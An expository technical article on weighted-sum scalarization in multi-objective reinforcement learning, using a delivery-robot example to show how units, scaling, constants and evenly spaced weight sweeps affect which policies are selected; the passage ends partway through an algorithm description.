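# Objective scaling, normalization and the meaning of weights in weighted-sum rewards

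## How a weighted sum turns several rewards into one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by giving it numerical rewards for what it does, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The standard theory assumes a single reward, but many tasks have several. The operator of a reservoir wants electricity from the turbines, water for irrigation and no floods. A self-driving truck should arrive early, use little energy and avoid hitting anyone. Designers usually multiply each reward by a number, its weight, and train the agent on the total of these products, which is a weighted sum. This procedure is called linear scalarization because it turns a list of numbers into one number (a scalar) with a linear formula.

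Other formulas exist, but Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes linear ones as by far the most popular. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a paper on testing agents with several objectives, attributes their popularity to their simplicity. Developers also train large language models on a weighted sum of rewards for qualities such as correctness, formatting and safety, and they normally fix the weights in advance (*SAW*, 2026).

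### The decision process and a delivery robot

The formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next, the probability of starting in each state, a discount factor and a reward function. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The reward for each step is a vector, a list with one number per objective, rather than the single number used in an ordinary Markov decision process. An objective is a quantity the agent should maximize, so quantities it should minimize are given a minus sign.

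Suppose a delivery robot's state records its location, the parcels it carries and its remaining charge, and its actions are turns, speeds and stops. At each step it receives two rewards. One is the number of parcels it hands over, and the other is the negative of the energy it draws from the battery, in kilowatt-hours (kWh).

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A deterministic policy prescribes one action per state, while a stochastic policy prescribes probabilities and draws the action at random. The return of a policy on objective *i* is the expected total reward it earns there:

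Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ(1) + γ·rᵢ(2) + γ²·rᵢ(3) + … ]

Here rᵢ(t) is the reward on objective *i* at step t, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a task that ends after a fixed time, such as a working day, designers can leave out the discounting, and the return is then the average total reward for the day.

Suppose the robot can follow four deterministic policies, from slow and thrifty to fast and wasteful:

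| Policy | Parcels per day | Energy per day (kWh) | Return vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | (40, −2) |
| B | 70 | 4 | (70, −4) |
| C | 90 | 7 | (90, −7) |
| D | 100 | 12 | (100, −12) |

With one objective, any two policies would compare as better, worse or equal. The table has two objectives, and no policy in it is best on both, because each row delivers more parcels than the row above but uses more energy. A policy that delivered 60 parcels for 5 kWh could still be ruled out, because it would be worse than B on both objectives. One policy dominates another when its return is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of return vectors that no other policy dominates, and it includes those of all four policies in the table.

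### Finding the best policy for one weight

Choosing among A, B, C and D takes some further statement about priorities, and the weights supply it. With return vector (V₁, …, Vₙ) and non-negative weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to 1, the scalarized return is

V_w = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

For the robot one number is enough, with w on parcels and 1−w on energy:

score = w × parcels − (1−w) × kWh

At w = 0.2 the four scores are:

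- A: 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 2 = 6.4
- B: 0.2 × 70 − 0.8 × 4 = 10.8
- C: 0.2 × 90 − 0.8 × 7 = 12.4
- D: 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 12 = 10.4

C has the highest score, so an agent that trains successfully on this weighted sum learns to deliver 90 parcels for 7 kWh. At w = 0.1, B scores highest, with 3.4 against 2.7 for C. The scores have no natural unit because they combine parcels and kilowatt-hours. Changing the unit of energy can therefore make the same weight favour a different policy.

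A real agent sees rewards one step at a time, so the designer weights the rewards at each step instead of the returns at the end. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) shows that both methods give the same number, because a return is an expected sum, and multiplying each term of a sum by a constant multiplies the whole sum by it. Weighting therefore produces an ordinary single-objective problem, which standard algorithms can solve, and a deterministic policy is always among its best solutions.

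Nonlinear formulas lose this property. Roijers and colleagues give an example with a Tchebycheff function, which penalizes mainly the largest weighted shortfall from a target. Suppose the target is 3 on each of two equally weighted objectives, and the agent earns (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next. The total, (3, 3), meets the target exactly and scores 0. Scored separately, each step misses the target on one objective and gets −1.515, for a sum of −3.03. An agent trained on the step-by-step scores would therefore be solving a different problem from the one its designer intended.

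Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales every score equally without changing the ranking, so requiring them to sum to 1 is a convention. If every weight is above zero, the winning policy is always on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher score. If a weight is zero, a dominated policy can tie for the highest score. For example, if energy had zero weight, D would tie with a policy that delivered the same 100 parcels for 15 kWh.

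### The policies that no weight selects

The winner always lies on the front, but a weighted sum may be unable to select some of the points there. If the robot had a fifth policy, E, which delivered 75 parcels for 5.5 kWh, none of the other four would dominate it, because B delivers fewer parcels and C uses more energy. Yet E would lose at every weight. The average of B and C is 80 parcels for 5.5 kWh, so at any positive w their average score is higher than E's, and at least one of them must beat E. At w = 0 only energy counts, and B uses less than E. On a graph of parcels against energy saved, E sits in a dent below the straight line from B to C. A weighted sum can select only points on the outer, convex boundary of the front, which is the outline a string would follow if pulled tight around the points.

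A person may well want a policy in such a dent. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it serves clients with different interests, but there may be no pair of weights that ranks it first.

How much this matters depends on whether the agent may randomize. If the robot tosses a coin each morning between B and C, it averages 80 parcels for 5.5 kWh, which dominates E and removes it from the front. Mixtures like this fill in the front's dents. Grand-Clément proves that, for processes with finitely many states and actions, the achievable return vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, its corners belong to deterministic policies, and every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some set of positive weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) also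 reports full coverage for stochastic policies and possible gaps for deterministic ones. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) warns that linear weights cannot select points in non-convex regions. This warning applies only where such regions exist, and letting the agent randomize freely removes them.

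Choosing at random is not always an option, though. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. Software also limits random choice. Many policies for robots with continuous movements output a single action or one bell curve around it. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that this restricts how well the policies can compromise between competing objectives.

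Even where mixtures are allowed, weights can reach the whole front only in a fairly weak sense, because no weight singles out a particular mixture. The coin-toss policy is best only at the one value of w where B and C have equal scores, and there it ties with B, C and every other mixture of the two. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) observes that in practice linear-weight methods tend to find the corners, and that ties of this kind can make the result switch from one solution to another.

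### Stating a trade-off and sweeping the weights

People use weights in two ways. A designer can state a trade-off in advance by deciding how much parcels should count against energy, writing down w, and training one policy. Or the designer can sweep w, training policies for many values and collecting their returns so that somebody can choose from the results.

Stating the weights works best when something other than the designer's judgment determines them. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company whose objectives are kilograms of different minerals. The weights are the prices per kilogram, rescaled to sum to 1. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, come close to this by expressing all three of a simulated truck's objectives in money: the revenue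 from arriving minus the cost of a collision; the driver's cost per second; and the price of each kilowatt-hour. Maximizing the sum with equal weights then maximizes the money left over after costs.

In most tasks, nothing specifies how much one objective is worth relative to another. The designer guesses some weights, trains the agent, watches what it does and changes the weights if the behaviour looks wrong. Hayes and colleagues call this a semi-blind manual process. The designer stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be far from the best one available because they have tried only a few weightings. Engineers also have to guess at preferences that someone else should decide, perhaps a government in the case of a reservoir. They cannot easily predict the effect of changing a weight either. For example, doubling the reward for power may not double a plant's power output.

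Sweeping the weight avoids having to guess it. For the robot, the weights 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 produce A, B, C and D respectively, and a dispatcher can pick 90 parcels for 7 kWh from the table without knowing w. Roijers and colleagues recommend showing people the options when their preferences are hard to put into numbers. Their example is a new train line that would make a transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. They argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They also see a use for a set of policies when the weights are definite but become known too late for planning, as when a transport planner must respond to the daily price of pollution credits and has no time to compute a new plan each day.

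Sweeping over a grid of weights takes more computation and may miss parts of the Pareto front. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) avoids the grid when the whole decision process is known. Its algorithm solves the problem for one arbitrary set of positive weights, then moves along the front from corner to corner. The deterministic policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state, so the algorithm has few candidates to check at each step.

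The standard for a good weight depends on whether it states a trade-off or is one of many tried in a sweep. A designer who states a trade-off needs to understand what the weight means, because a misunderstanding directly affects the agent's behaviour. In a sweep, it hardly matters what a weight of 0.2 means, as long as the weights together find all the policies worth seeing.

A third arrangement combines the two. Pathare and colleagues train a single network that takes the weights as an input, so that an operator can change the truck's driving style without retraining. Training covers a range of weights, as in a sweep, but whoever sets the input afterwards is again stating a trade-off and expects the truck to drive accordingly. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that an agent can ignore the weights it receives and still score well on the field's usual measures, so a failure to follow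 them can go unnoticed.

Both uses of weights raise questions that the formula does not directly answer. If w = 0.2 leads to one policy with energy in kilowatt-hours and another with energy in watt-hours, in what sense does it measure the importance of parcels? Why does moving w from 0.13 to 0.14 take the robot from 70 parcels to 90, when moving it from 0.4 to 0.9 changes nothing? Why do evenly spaced weights produce some parts of the front many times and skip others? Designers often rescale the rewards before adding them, so what does each way of rescaling assume? There is evidence that these difficulties arise in practice. Abdolmaleki and colleagues write that objectives in different units drive practitioners to trial and error, and *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with several rewards, reports that changing the weights does not always have the intended effect when one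 objective is much harder than another. Somebody also has to choose the weights, so it matters whether people can say which ones they want, and how designers settle on them when people cannot.

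## What a weight means and why it depends on units

In a weighted sum, a weight appears only as a factor in front of a return. If a designer multiplies all the rewards for objective *i* by a positive constant c, its return grows by the same factor, and its term in the sum becomes

wᵢ × (c·Vᵢ) = (c·wᵢ) × Vᵢ

Multiplying an objective by c has the same effect as multiplying its weight by c. The learning algorithm receives only the total reward, so it cannot distinguish the two changes.

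### Equal weights in three units

A change of unit is a multiplication of this kind. One kilowatt-hour equals 3.6 megajoules (MJ) or 1,000 watt-hours (Wh). Suppose the designer of the delivery robot regards parcels and energy as equally important and sets both weights to 0.5. The scores depend on which unit the energy meter reports:

| Policy | Score with energy in kWh | Score with energy in MJ | Score with energy in Wh |
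|---|---|---|---|
| A (40 parcels, 2 kWh) | 19 | 16.4 | **−980** |
| B (70 parcels, 4 kWh) | 33 | 27.8 | −1,965 |
| C (90 parcels, 7 kWh) | 41.5 | **32.4** | −3,455 |
| D (100 parcels, 12 kWh) | **44** | 28.4 | −5,950 |

The weighted sum selects D when energy is measured in kilowatt-hours, C in megajoules and A in watt-hours, although the robot, its battery and its route are the same in all three columns. In watt-hours, the 60-parcel difference between A and D changes the score by 30 points, while the energy difference changes it by 5,000, so the robot would behave almost as if parcels did not count.

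Some units are easy to overlook because nobody writes them down. If an agent loses one point per time step for slowness, the length of a step is part of the unit. An engineer who makes the simulator run at 20 steps per second instead of 10 doubles the penalty per second but leaves the reward for handing over a parcel unchanged. *OptArgus* (2026), a paper on finding errors in optimization models written by language models, lists nearly equal weights on terms of very different scale as a typical mistake. According to the paper, an objective can then appear in the formula but have no practical influence on the decision.

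To keep the same policy after a change of unit, the designer divides the objective's weight by the factor that multiplied the objective, then divides all the weights by their new total so they sum to 1 again. At w = 0.2 with energy in kilowatt-hours, the weights are 0.2 on parcels and 0.8 on energy. In megajoules, the energy weight becomes 0.8 / 3.6 = 0.222, the total is 0.422, and the rescaled weights are 0.474 and 0.526. In watt-hours, the rescaled weights are 0.996 and 0.004. All three pairs select C. A reader who saw only the weights would probably guess that the first designer cared mostly about energy, the second was undecided, and the third cared almost only about parcels.

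### The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate

The amount of one objective that makes up for a loss on another stays constant across these conversions. Using one more kilowatt-hour lowers the robot's score by 1−w, and delivering one more parcel raises it by w, so it takes (1−w)/w parcels to offset a kilowatt-hour. At w = 0.2, the exchange rate is 4 parcels per kWh, which is the same as 1.11 parcels per MJ or 0.004 parcels per Wh. With any number of objectives, wᵢ/wⱼ units of objective *j* offset one unit of objective *i*.

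*Transforming Design Spaces Using Pareto-Laplace Filters* (2024), a paper on engineering design, gives each weight the unit of the total divided by the unit of its objective. If the total is expressed in the unit of one objective, that objective's weight is 1 and the other weights work like exchange rates between currencies. For the robot, the score in parcels at w = 0.2 is parcels − 4 × kWh, which is 62 for C and 52 for D. The meaning of equal weights is independent of units only if the objectives already share a unit, as in the simulated truck whose designers expressed arrival, time and energy in money.

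The exchange rate also explains why C wins. Going from A to B brings 30 parcels for 2 kWh, or 15 parcels per kWh. Going from B to C brings 6.7 per kWh, and going from C to D only 2. At a rate of 4 parcels per kWh, the first two steps raise the weighted sum and the third lowers it. On a graph of parcels against energy used, these gains per kWh are the slopes of the lines joining neighbouring policies, and the winner is the point where the slope falls below the exchange rate. If the front is a smooth curve, the slope at the winning point equals the exchange rate. The manual for MATLAB's *Optimization Toolbox* (2005) describes the same geometry, in which the weights set the slope of a straight line and the solution is where that line just touches the boundary of what is achievable.

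The weights thus set an exchange rate for the next unit, which can differ greatly from the average rate. C delivers almost 13 parcels per kWh over the whole day, more than three times the exchange rate that selects it. The weights also do not depend on the size of the operation. Two identical robots have twice the returns of one, but the same weights select C for both. *Transforming Design Spaces Using Pareto-Laplace Filters* compares weights to pressure because pressure, unlike physical weight, does not grow with the size of a system.

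*Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) proves that for almost every set of positive weights, at most one vector of objective values is optimal. Apart from ties, then, the weights determine the trade-off, but at a corner of the front many different weights lead to the same one. C is the best policy at every exchange rate between 2 and 6.7 parcels per kWh, so someone who sees the robot follow C can infer only that its designer's rate was in that range.

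### Why relative importance is a different quantity

Many researchers instead say that weights encode the relative importance of objectives. De las Heras Molins and colleagues count this as an advantage of linear weights because it makes them easy to interpret. Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben (2023), in *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives*, also refer to relative importance, shortly before explaining that the weights define a slope. The MATLAB manual, however, warns that weights need not correspond directly to relative importance.

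The manual is right, because importance has no unit. "Parcels are twice as important as energy" is the same opinion whether the robot's meter reads in joules or kilowatt-hours, but the number of parcels that offsets one unit of energy depends on which unit the meter uses. To get an exchange rate from the opinion, someone has to specify how many parcels they are comparing with how much energy.

*Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering* (Marler and Arora, 2004) says that the relative value of the weights generally reflects the relative importance of the objectives, but that people often misinterpret weights, so choosing them by intuition is inefficient. It describes several systematic alternatives. In a ranking method, the least important objective gets a weight of 1, and the weights increase in equal whole-number steps for more important objectives. In rating methods,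 the decision-maker assigns each objective its own value. In paired comparisons, the decision-maker compares two objectives at a time, which takes 10 comparisons for five objectives.

Setting weights by ranking the objectives can easily go wrong for the robot. If parcels rank above energy, they get a weight of 2 to energy's 1, or w = 0.67. The robot then follows D if energy is measured in kilowatt-hours or megajoules, but switches to A if it is measured in watt-hours. A gives the worst available result for parcels, even though they ranked first. More careful ratings would make the weights more precise but leave the same defect, unless the questions specified amounts. Designers often rescale the objectives to a common range first, which makes the weights depend on that range instead of on the unit. However, people asked about importance tend not to adjust their answers enough when the range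 changes.

A second limitation, which would remain even if the designer thought entirely in exchange rates, is that constant weights imply the same exchange rate everywhere. Marler and Arora use the term preference function for the rule in a decision-maker's mind that would rank all possible outcomes perfectly. Citing work by the engineer Achille Messac, they state that a weighted sum can reproduce this function accurately only if the weights vary with the objectives. *Hierarchical Bayesian Approach for Improving Weights for Solving Multi-Objective Route Optimization Problem* (2020) credits Marler and Arora with a related point, that the method gives only a linear estimate of the preference function.

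Suppose the robot's depot has solar panels that supply 5 kWh a day. The owner values this energy at 1 parcel per kWh, but has to buy anything beyond it at a price worth 12 parcels per kWh, and the robot uses the same amount every day. Measured in parcels, the true values of the four policies are then 38 for A, 66 for B, 61 for C and 11 for D. Here is how three constant rates rank them:

| Exchange rate (parcels per kWh) | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
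|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's true values | 38 | 66 | 61 | 11 | B, C, A, D |
| 1 | 38 | 66 | 83 | 88 | D, C, B, A |
| 12 | 16 | 22 | 6 | −44 | B, A, C, D |
| 7 | 26 | 42 | 41 | 16 | B, C, A, D |

The price of solar energy selects D, which the owner likes least. The price of bought energy selects B, but it puts A above C, so the robot would make the wrong choice if B became unavailable. A rate of 7 ranks all four correctly, but nobody pays that price for energy, and to find it the owner would have to know the four policies. Marler and Arora point out that someone who sets weights in advance is expressing an opinion about the outcomes they anticipate. If they anticipate the wrong outcomes, sensible weights can still lead to an unacceptable result.

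### What happens when a weight goes up

Even without an exact interpretation, designers expect that an objective will do better if they raise its weight. A short proof shows how far they can rely on this. Let v be an optimal return vector for weights w, and v′ an optimal one for weights w′. A dot between two vectors means multiplying their matching entries and adding the products, so w·v is the score of v under w. Because each vector is optimal for its own weights,

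w·v ≥ w·v′  and  w′·v′ ≥ w′·v

Moving everything to the left gives w·(v−v′) ≥ 0 and −w′·(v−v′) ≥ 0. Adding these two lines gives the monotonicity inequality:

(w−w′)·(v−v′) ≥ 0

With two objectives, suppose the first weight rises by Δ and the second falls by Δ. The inequality then means that the change in the first return is at least as large as the change in the second. If the first return fell, the second would fall at least as much, so the new policy would be worse than the old one on both objectives and could not be optimal for any weights. The first return therefore cannot fall, and by the same reasoning the second cannot rise. Raimundo and colleagues prove this two-objective result for minimization problems.

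The guarantee covers the direction of the change but not its size, which can be zero. With energy in kilowatt-hours, for example, the robot stays at D as w rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best policy for each set of weights, so it can be used to check the training. If a robot trained at a higher w delivers fewer parcels, either one of the training runs failed to reach its optimum or the measurement was noisy.

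An older algorithm called Non-Inferior Set Estimation uses these properties to search for the corners of a two-objective front. For the robot, it would start with the extremes, A and D, and calculate the exchange rate at which they tie, 6 parcels per kWh. C is the best policy at that rate. A and C tie at 10 parcels per kWh, where B is best. Each new policy must lie between the two that produced its weights. Raimundo and colleagues show that this method can fail with three or more objectives. The weights that make the known solutions tie can include negative numbers, and even when all the weights are positive, the new solution may lie outside the region between the old ones.

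The inequality holds for any number of objectives, but it constrains each one less when there are more of them. Consider two policies for a robot that earns up to 10 points each for speed, saving energy and being quiet. P earns (10, 10, 5) and Q earns (9, 5, 10). With weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), P wins by 8 to 7.8. To get more speed, the designer shifts 0.1 of the weight from energy to speed, giving (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Now Q wins by 8.2 to 8, and the robot is slower than before. P's main advantage over Q was its energy saving. With less weight on energy, Q's quietness was enough for it to win despite its lower speed.

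This cannot happen if the designer raises one weight and shrinks all the others in proportion. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, so this is equivalent to raising the first weight alone. Every entry of w−w′ except the first is then zero, and the inequality implies that the first return does not fall. In the example, the weights would be (0.3, 0.35, 0.35), and P would still win. The other returns can rise or fall. For example, more weight on speed might lead to a shorter route that also saves energy.

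### Constants matter when episodes differ in length

Multiplying a reward by a constant is equivalent to changing its weight. No change of weight can reproduce the effect of adding a constant, which in reinforcement learning depends on when an episode (one complete run of the task) ends.

If a designer adds b to an objective's reward at every step, an episode of T steps gains

b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ)

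or simply bT without discounting. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount and the ranking stays as it was. If the agent's behaviour affects the length, the constant becomes a reward or penalty for taking longer.

Suppose the robot's task ends when it has delivered 60 parcels. A fast policy takes 10 steps and uses 5 kWh, and a slow one takes 40 steps and uses 3 kWh. With equal weights and no discounting, the slow policy scores higher, 28.5 to 27.5. Now suppose the designer subtracts 0.1 from the parcel reward at every step, perhaps to bring its average closer to zero. After weighting, this lowers the fast policy's score by 0.5 and the slow one's by 2, so the fast policy scores higher, 27 to 26.5. The subtraction in effect adds a third objective, finishing early, and its strength depends on the weight on parcels. At w = 0.9, it would lower the score by 0.09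 per step instead of 0.05.

### Weights on rewards learned from comparisons

Developers often learn a reward by fitting it to people's choices between pairs of examples of behaviour. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one example depends only on the difference between the two total rewards. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring the one with the higher reward, and a difference of 2 to 88%. The unit of such a reward therefore reflects how consistently people choose. If raters agree strongly about safety but are divided about style, the safety reward will tend to have larger differences, and equal weights will favour safety for that reason alone.

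A constant added to both totals cancels out, so comparisons determine this kind of reward only up to a constant. The constant is harmless in tasks of fixed length. But if people compared clips of equal length and the agent then works in episodes of varying length, the constant gives the agent an arbitrary incentive to finish early or late.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning several objectives from one set of comparisons introduces further ambiguity. In its setting, an expert can prefer either of two examples, call them equal, or call them incomparable because each is better on a different objective. The model predicts the answer from the sum and spread of the reward differences between the examples across all objectives. Any change to the rewards that preserves both the sum and the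 spread gives the same predictions, so no amount of data can rule it out. The expert's sensitivity to conflict between objectives is also unknown. The same answers could come from a sensitive expert and small conflicts or from a less sensitive expert and large ones, so the researchers have to assume a value for the sensitivity.

Drago and colleagues work out what this does to the weights. Let d be the number of objectives and u the equal weights (1/d, …, 1/d). A weight vector w on the learned rewards acts on the true rewards as

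w̃ = u + c·Uᵀ(w − u)

Here c is the expert's true sensitivity divided by the assumed one, and U is an unknown rotation or reflection that leaves equal weights in place (Uᵀ is its transpose, which reverses it). With two objectives, U can at most swap their labels. Suppose there is no swap and the assumed sensitivity is twice the true one, so c = 0.5. The learned speed reward is then three quarters speed and one quarter safety. A weight of 0.9 on it acts as a weight of 0.7 on true speed, and varying the learned weight from 0 to 1 varies the true weight only from 0.25 to 0.75. The resulting policies are still on the true Pareto front, but they cover only part of it, and the weights do not match the true trade-offs.

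With three objectives there are infinitely many possible rotations. For example, a half-turn with c = 1 converts the weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) into (0.17, 0.42, 0.42), so the objective the designer meant to emphasize counts least. Under the same rotation, putting all the weight on the first learned reward would be equivalent to weighting the true objectives (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67), which rewards the agent for doing badly on the first one. Drago and colleagues prove that weights within 0.41 of equal weights still give Pareto-optimal policies, and that exactly equal weights keep their meaning under any rotation. Beyond that distance, they can guarantee only approximate optimality for three objectives, and their guarantees become vacuous for more than three.

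These formulas depend on a particular model of how experts answer, and a different model would allow different ambiguities. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four possible answers can identify only a limited number of objectives in any case. Other researchers ask a separate question about each objective, so answers about safety, for example, affect only the safety reward. This prevents the rewards from mixing, but the unit of each learned reward still depends on how consistently people answered.

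## Why evenly spaced weights cover the front unevenly

Designers who sweep the weight usually try an evenly spaced grid of values. For the delivery robot, such a grid might be the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With energy in kilowatt-hours, a weight of 0 selects policy A, 0.1 selects B, 0.2 and 0.3 select C, and the other seven all select D. Seven of the eleven training runs therefore repeat a policy that the designer already has.

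The exchange rates at which the winner changes correspond to weights of 0.0625, 0.130 and 0.333. D wins at every weight above 0.333, or two thirds of the range. A finer grid finds D in about the same proportion: of 101 evenly spaced weights, 67 select it. A different unit moves the thresholds and changes the tally:

| Unit of energy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kWh | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| MJ | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
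| Wh | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When energy is measured in watt-hours, the sweep misses B and C, so a designer who saw only its results might conclude that no compromise between the robot's objectives is possible.

*Regret-Based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multiobjective Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Wilde and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern for a car-like vehicle driving from one fixed position to another. The objectives are a short path and a comfortable ride, with discomfort calculated from sudden changes in acceleration. Evenly spaced weights produced several nearly identical paths and left a large gap in the front.

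Duplicates waste computation, which matters most when each run needs a lot of it, as when a developer trains one language model per weight. They can also distort what a robot learns about its user. Engineers often show people a set of precomputed behaviours and infer each person's weights from their choices, using a model in which the probability of choosing an option grows with its reward. Botros and colleagues cite evidence that similar options strongly influence this model. If the set contained seven copies of D, for example, D would get seven shares of the probability.

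Much research on evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of solutions at once, has focused on spreading weights evenly when there are many objectives. *UMOEA/D* (2024) notes that evenly spaced weights do not necessarily lead to evenly spaced solutions.

### A quarter-circle front

The robot has only four policies, so its tally was bound to be lumpy. But a perfectly smooth front has the same problem. Suppose the achievable trade-offs form a quarter of a circle with radius 1, so that V₁² + V₂² = 1 and neither return is negative. The weighted sum is highest at the point that lies in the same direction from the origin as the weight vector (w, 1−w). If θ is the angle between that direction and the axis of the first objective, then

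tan θ = (1−w)/w

At w = 0 the angle is 90 degrees, at w = 0.5 it is 45 degrees, and at w = 1 it is zero. Differentiating θ gives the traversal speed, which is the distance the optimal point moves along the front per unit change of weight:

v(w) = 1 / (w² + (1−w)²)

The speed is 1 at either end and 2 in the middle, so with a fine grid of weights, neighbouring points are twice as far apart in the middle as at the ends. With weight steps of 0.1, the gaps grow from 6.3 degrees at the ends to 11.3 degrees on either side of the middle.

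This distortion is mild, but a change of unit can make it severe. If the designer multiplies the first objective by 10, equal weights act as weights in the ratio 10 to 1 did before, and they select a point about 6 degrees from the first axis, measured on the original circle. Selecting the 45-degree point now requires a weight of 1/11 on the first objective. On the eleven-weight grid, the step from 0 to 0.1 covers 48 degrees, more than half the front, while the six weights from 0.5 to 1 all select points within 6 degrees of each other.

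### Slope and curvature

Das and Dennis (1997) explain the problem geometrically in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*. Each weight selects the point with a matching slope, so a sweep visits the front in order of slope, and the slope may change quickly in one place and hardly at all in another. They also assume a shape for the front, space points evenly along it and calculate which weights would select them. These weights are often very unevenly spaced.

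With two objectives and a smooth front, the traversal speed has two factors. One is how fast the direction of the weight vector turns as w changes. This is 1/(w² + (1−w)²), whatever the front looks like. The other is how far the optimal point moves for a given turn, which is the radius of curvature R, the radius of the circle that fits the front most closely at that point. The speed is their product:

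v(w) = R(w) / (w² + (1−w)²)

A nearly straight stretch has a large R, so a small change in weight moves the optimal point a long way along it. At a sharp bend R is small, and many weights select almost the same point. The robot's front is the extreme case, because R is zero at its corners. The weight can change there without changing the policy, and the optimal point jumps across the straight edges between corners.

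Evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced points on the front only if v is constant, so R must be proportional to w² + (1−w)². The front would have to bend exactly twice as sharply at w = 0.5 as at its two ends, and follow the same formula everywhere in between. Nothing in a typical environment would cause this. Even if a front had this shape, changing the unit of one objective would generally make the points unevenly spaced.

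Points can also crowd together in the middle instead of at the ends. Suppose two people share a room, one wants it at 20 °C and the other at 21 °C, and each person's return is minus the square of the difference from the temperature they want. With weight w on the first person, the best setting is 21 − w degrees, so even weights give perfectly even temperatures. The returns, however, are −(1−w)² and −w², and the traversal speed is

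v(w) = 2·√(w² + (1−w)²)

This is 2 at the ends and 1.41 in the middle. The sweep can count as even or uneven here, depending on whether the designer looks at the thermostat or the returns.

### Choosing weights by distance along the front

If the traversal speed is known, a designer can compensate for it. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, do this by adding up the speed to get the distance travelled along the front, its arc length, between weight 0 and weight w:

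s(w) = ∫₀ʷ v(p) dp

Dividing by the total length gives the fraction of the front that lies behind the current point:

Φ(w) = s(w) / s(1)

If Φ(0.3) were 0.6, for example, the weights from 0 to 0.3 would cover 60% of the front. Φ rises from 0 to 1, so it has the form of a cumulative distribution over weights, with density v(w)/s(1). Drawing weights from this distribution puts more of them where the point moves fast, which spreads the resulting points uniformly along the front. Histogram equalization uses a similar correction to spread out the brightness levels in a photograph.

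To get N + 1 evenly spaced points, the designer inverts Φ:

wₙ = Φ⁻¹(n/N), for n = 0, 1, …, N

For the quarter circle, Φ(w) = (2/π)·arctan(w/(1−w)), so five evenly spaced points on the front require weights of 0, 0.293, 0.5, 0.707 and 1. Jiang and colleagues point out that someone who already has a preference can choose a position, such as 30% of the way along the front, and use the same formula to convert it to a weight.

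The derivation assumes that each weight has a single best solution, that this solution changes smoothly as the weight changes, and that it never stops changing. An ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions, such as the robot's, does not meet these conditions. Jiang and colleagues meet them by penalizing the agent for departing from a reference policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Developers commonly add such a penalty when they train language models, to keep the new model close to the original.

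The formula is simplest for a bandit, a problem with one state in which the agent only chooses among several options, called arms. Let R₁(a) and R₂(a) be the average rewards of arm *a* on the two objectives. The best policy chooses each arm with a probability proportional to

π_ref(a) · exp[ (w·R₁(a) + (1−w)·R₂(a)) / β ]

where π_ref(a) is its probability under the reference policy. The traversal speed is then

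v(w) = (1/β) · √(w² + (1−w)²) · Var(R₁ − R₂)

Here Var is the variance of the difference between an arm's two rewards when the agent draws the arm from that policy. It is large while the agent divides its choices between arms that favour different objectives, and falls towards zero as the agent settles on one arm. The distances in this formula are between returns with the charge already subtracted.

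Weakening the KL penalty extends the front but makes an even grid of weights worse at covering it. A bandit with two arms shows this, where one arm earns (1, 0), the other earns (0, 1), and the reference policy chooses each half the time. With β = 1, the speed along the front stays between 0.71 and 0.79, so evenly spaced weights work well, but the penalty keeps the probability of choosing the first arm between 27% and 73%. With β = 0.1, that probability ranges from almost 0% to almost 100%, but about three quarters of the front lies between the weights 0.4 and 0.6. Five evenly spaced points on the front require weights of 0, 0.444, 0.5, 0.556 and 1. On an even grid, the policy for a weight of 0.25 chooses the first arm only 0.7% of the time, almost the same as for a weight of 0.

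In practice the agent has to estimate the average rewards by trying the arms. Jiang and colleagues show that the error in Φ then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials.

### When the front is unknown

Jiang and colleagues also derive the speed for problems with many states, but their formula requires the optimal policy at every weight, and finding such policies was the purpose of the sweep. Their algorithm therefore estimates the front and corrects the weights in alternation:

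1. Start with N + 1 evenly spaced weights.
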